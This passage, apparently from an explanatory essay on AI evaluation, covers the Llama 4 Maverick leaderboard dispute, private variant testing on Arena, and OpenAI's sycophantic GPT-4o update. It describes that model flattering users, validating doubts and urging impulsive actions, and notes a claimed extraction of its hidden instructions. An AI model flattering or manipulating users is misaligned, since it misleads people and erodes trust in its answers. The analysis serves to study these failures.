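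Meta had disclosed part of this. The launch announcement credits the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". A spokesperson later said the company often tries different variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed reports of uneven quality on early problems at the services hosting the models. The Decoder later quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying that results were "fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks.

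In this case, one company produced two versions of a model that ranked about 30 places apart in human votes, but it's less clear why. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and Markdown, as the regression measures them, account for little of the gap. Also controlling for tone lowered it further, but one version may also have been better at conversation.

The released model wasn't poor by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. Arena ranks can also exaggerate differences, because many models had nearly the same score.

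### Private entries and the best of many scores

A company can also gain an advantage by testing many versions privately and releasing the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. Among the models tested between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

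As with best-of-n sampling, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of how much this raises a score, about 100 points with 10 variants and about 50 with 20. They must rest on different assumptions, because more variants should raise the score more. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87, so the estimates imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that it is unrelated to real Arena scores.

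Part of the real spread in scores is due to chance in the votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena says a 17-point gap is unremarkable, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive after the release. An 11-point boost would turn an even match into a 51.6% win rate.

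The rest of the spread comes from real differences between variants. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though their margins of error overlapped slightly. New votes don't remove this advantage, because the chosen version does win more often. Arena considers that a good thing, since it helps companies find their best model. But picking one of 27 variants by votes is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so it also favours qualities that voters overrate.

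The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024) had published rules for testing unreleased models, which let a company receive its results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settled. Arena says every company could use them. But its reply also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but it was much less obvious that companies could test many versions at once. Neither side is neutral, since Arena is defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

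### Who gets the data

Private entries also give companies data, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data, Google 19.2%, all 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models combined 8.9%. Arena replied that the share of open models is 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. But the researchers' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so most of this dispute is about what counts as open.

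The data are useful partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit of training on such data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with different shares of Arena data in the mix. The total amount of training was the same each time:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
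|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. Arena correctly replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The abstract does name Arena-Hard, but readers could easily mistake the number for a claim about human votes.

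Singh and colleagues infer too much from the lack of improvement on MMLU when they conclude that the gain is specific to Arena and suggests overfitting. A model can become much better at answering chat requests without knowing more. Chat prompts from outside Arena, judged by people, would have been a better test. The experiment does show that training on Arena-style requests helps a lot on Arena-style tests, and that companies with more of the data have an advantage.

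### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. People soon noticed that the model praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

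OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a user proudly presents a dinner plan that costs twice their budget. The main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

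Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

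The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it shared a weakness with the reward, much as a benchmark judge can share one with a reward model. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had just been trained to earn more thumbs-up. The trial was also short. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

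The new reward is a plausible cause of the flattery, but not an established one. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training runs that left out one of the changes. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found wording that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI's first emergency fix changed those instructions, but that could reduce flattery even if the instructions hadn't caused it.

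The GPT-4o and Maverick cases are good evidence that models tuned to please people get past large companies' tests and, in GPT-4o's case, reach hundreds of millions of users. They provide little evidence about which part of training is responsible.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to list known limitations when it announces updates.

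### Arena's rules in late 2026

Companies still enter their newest models. In September 2026, Arena added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to its text leaderboard. Many entries specify a reasoning level, such as "high" or "max", so their ranks apply to that level and may not apply to the default in a company's app.

Arena has changed its rules since the Maverick case. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated in April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A company may show a model on Arena up to two weeks before its wider release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

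Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, with no fixed limit, and withdraw unreleased models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to stop allowing companies to withdraw scores and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after its release. This helps correct scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the variant that best suits voters' tastes. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the companies. It did adopt the researchers' request for a public list of retired models.

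In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it turns into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. LLM judges have similar biases, but here the second bias may only mean that people like a conversation to continue in the same style. Arena now includes a term for each bias in its regression.

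Arena now also measures things other than votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out longer tasks by signals such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or have to repeat a request. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

These measures can also reward the wrong thing. The first version of the steerability score checked whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September. In October it also changed how it counts failed computer commands. Simple rules had misjudged many of them, and an LLM judge now decides which failures were the model's fault.
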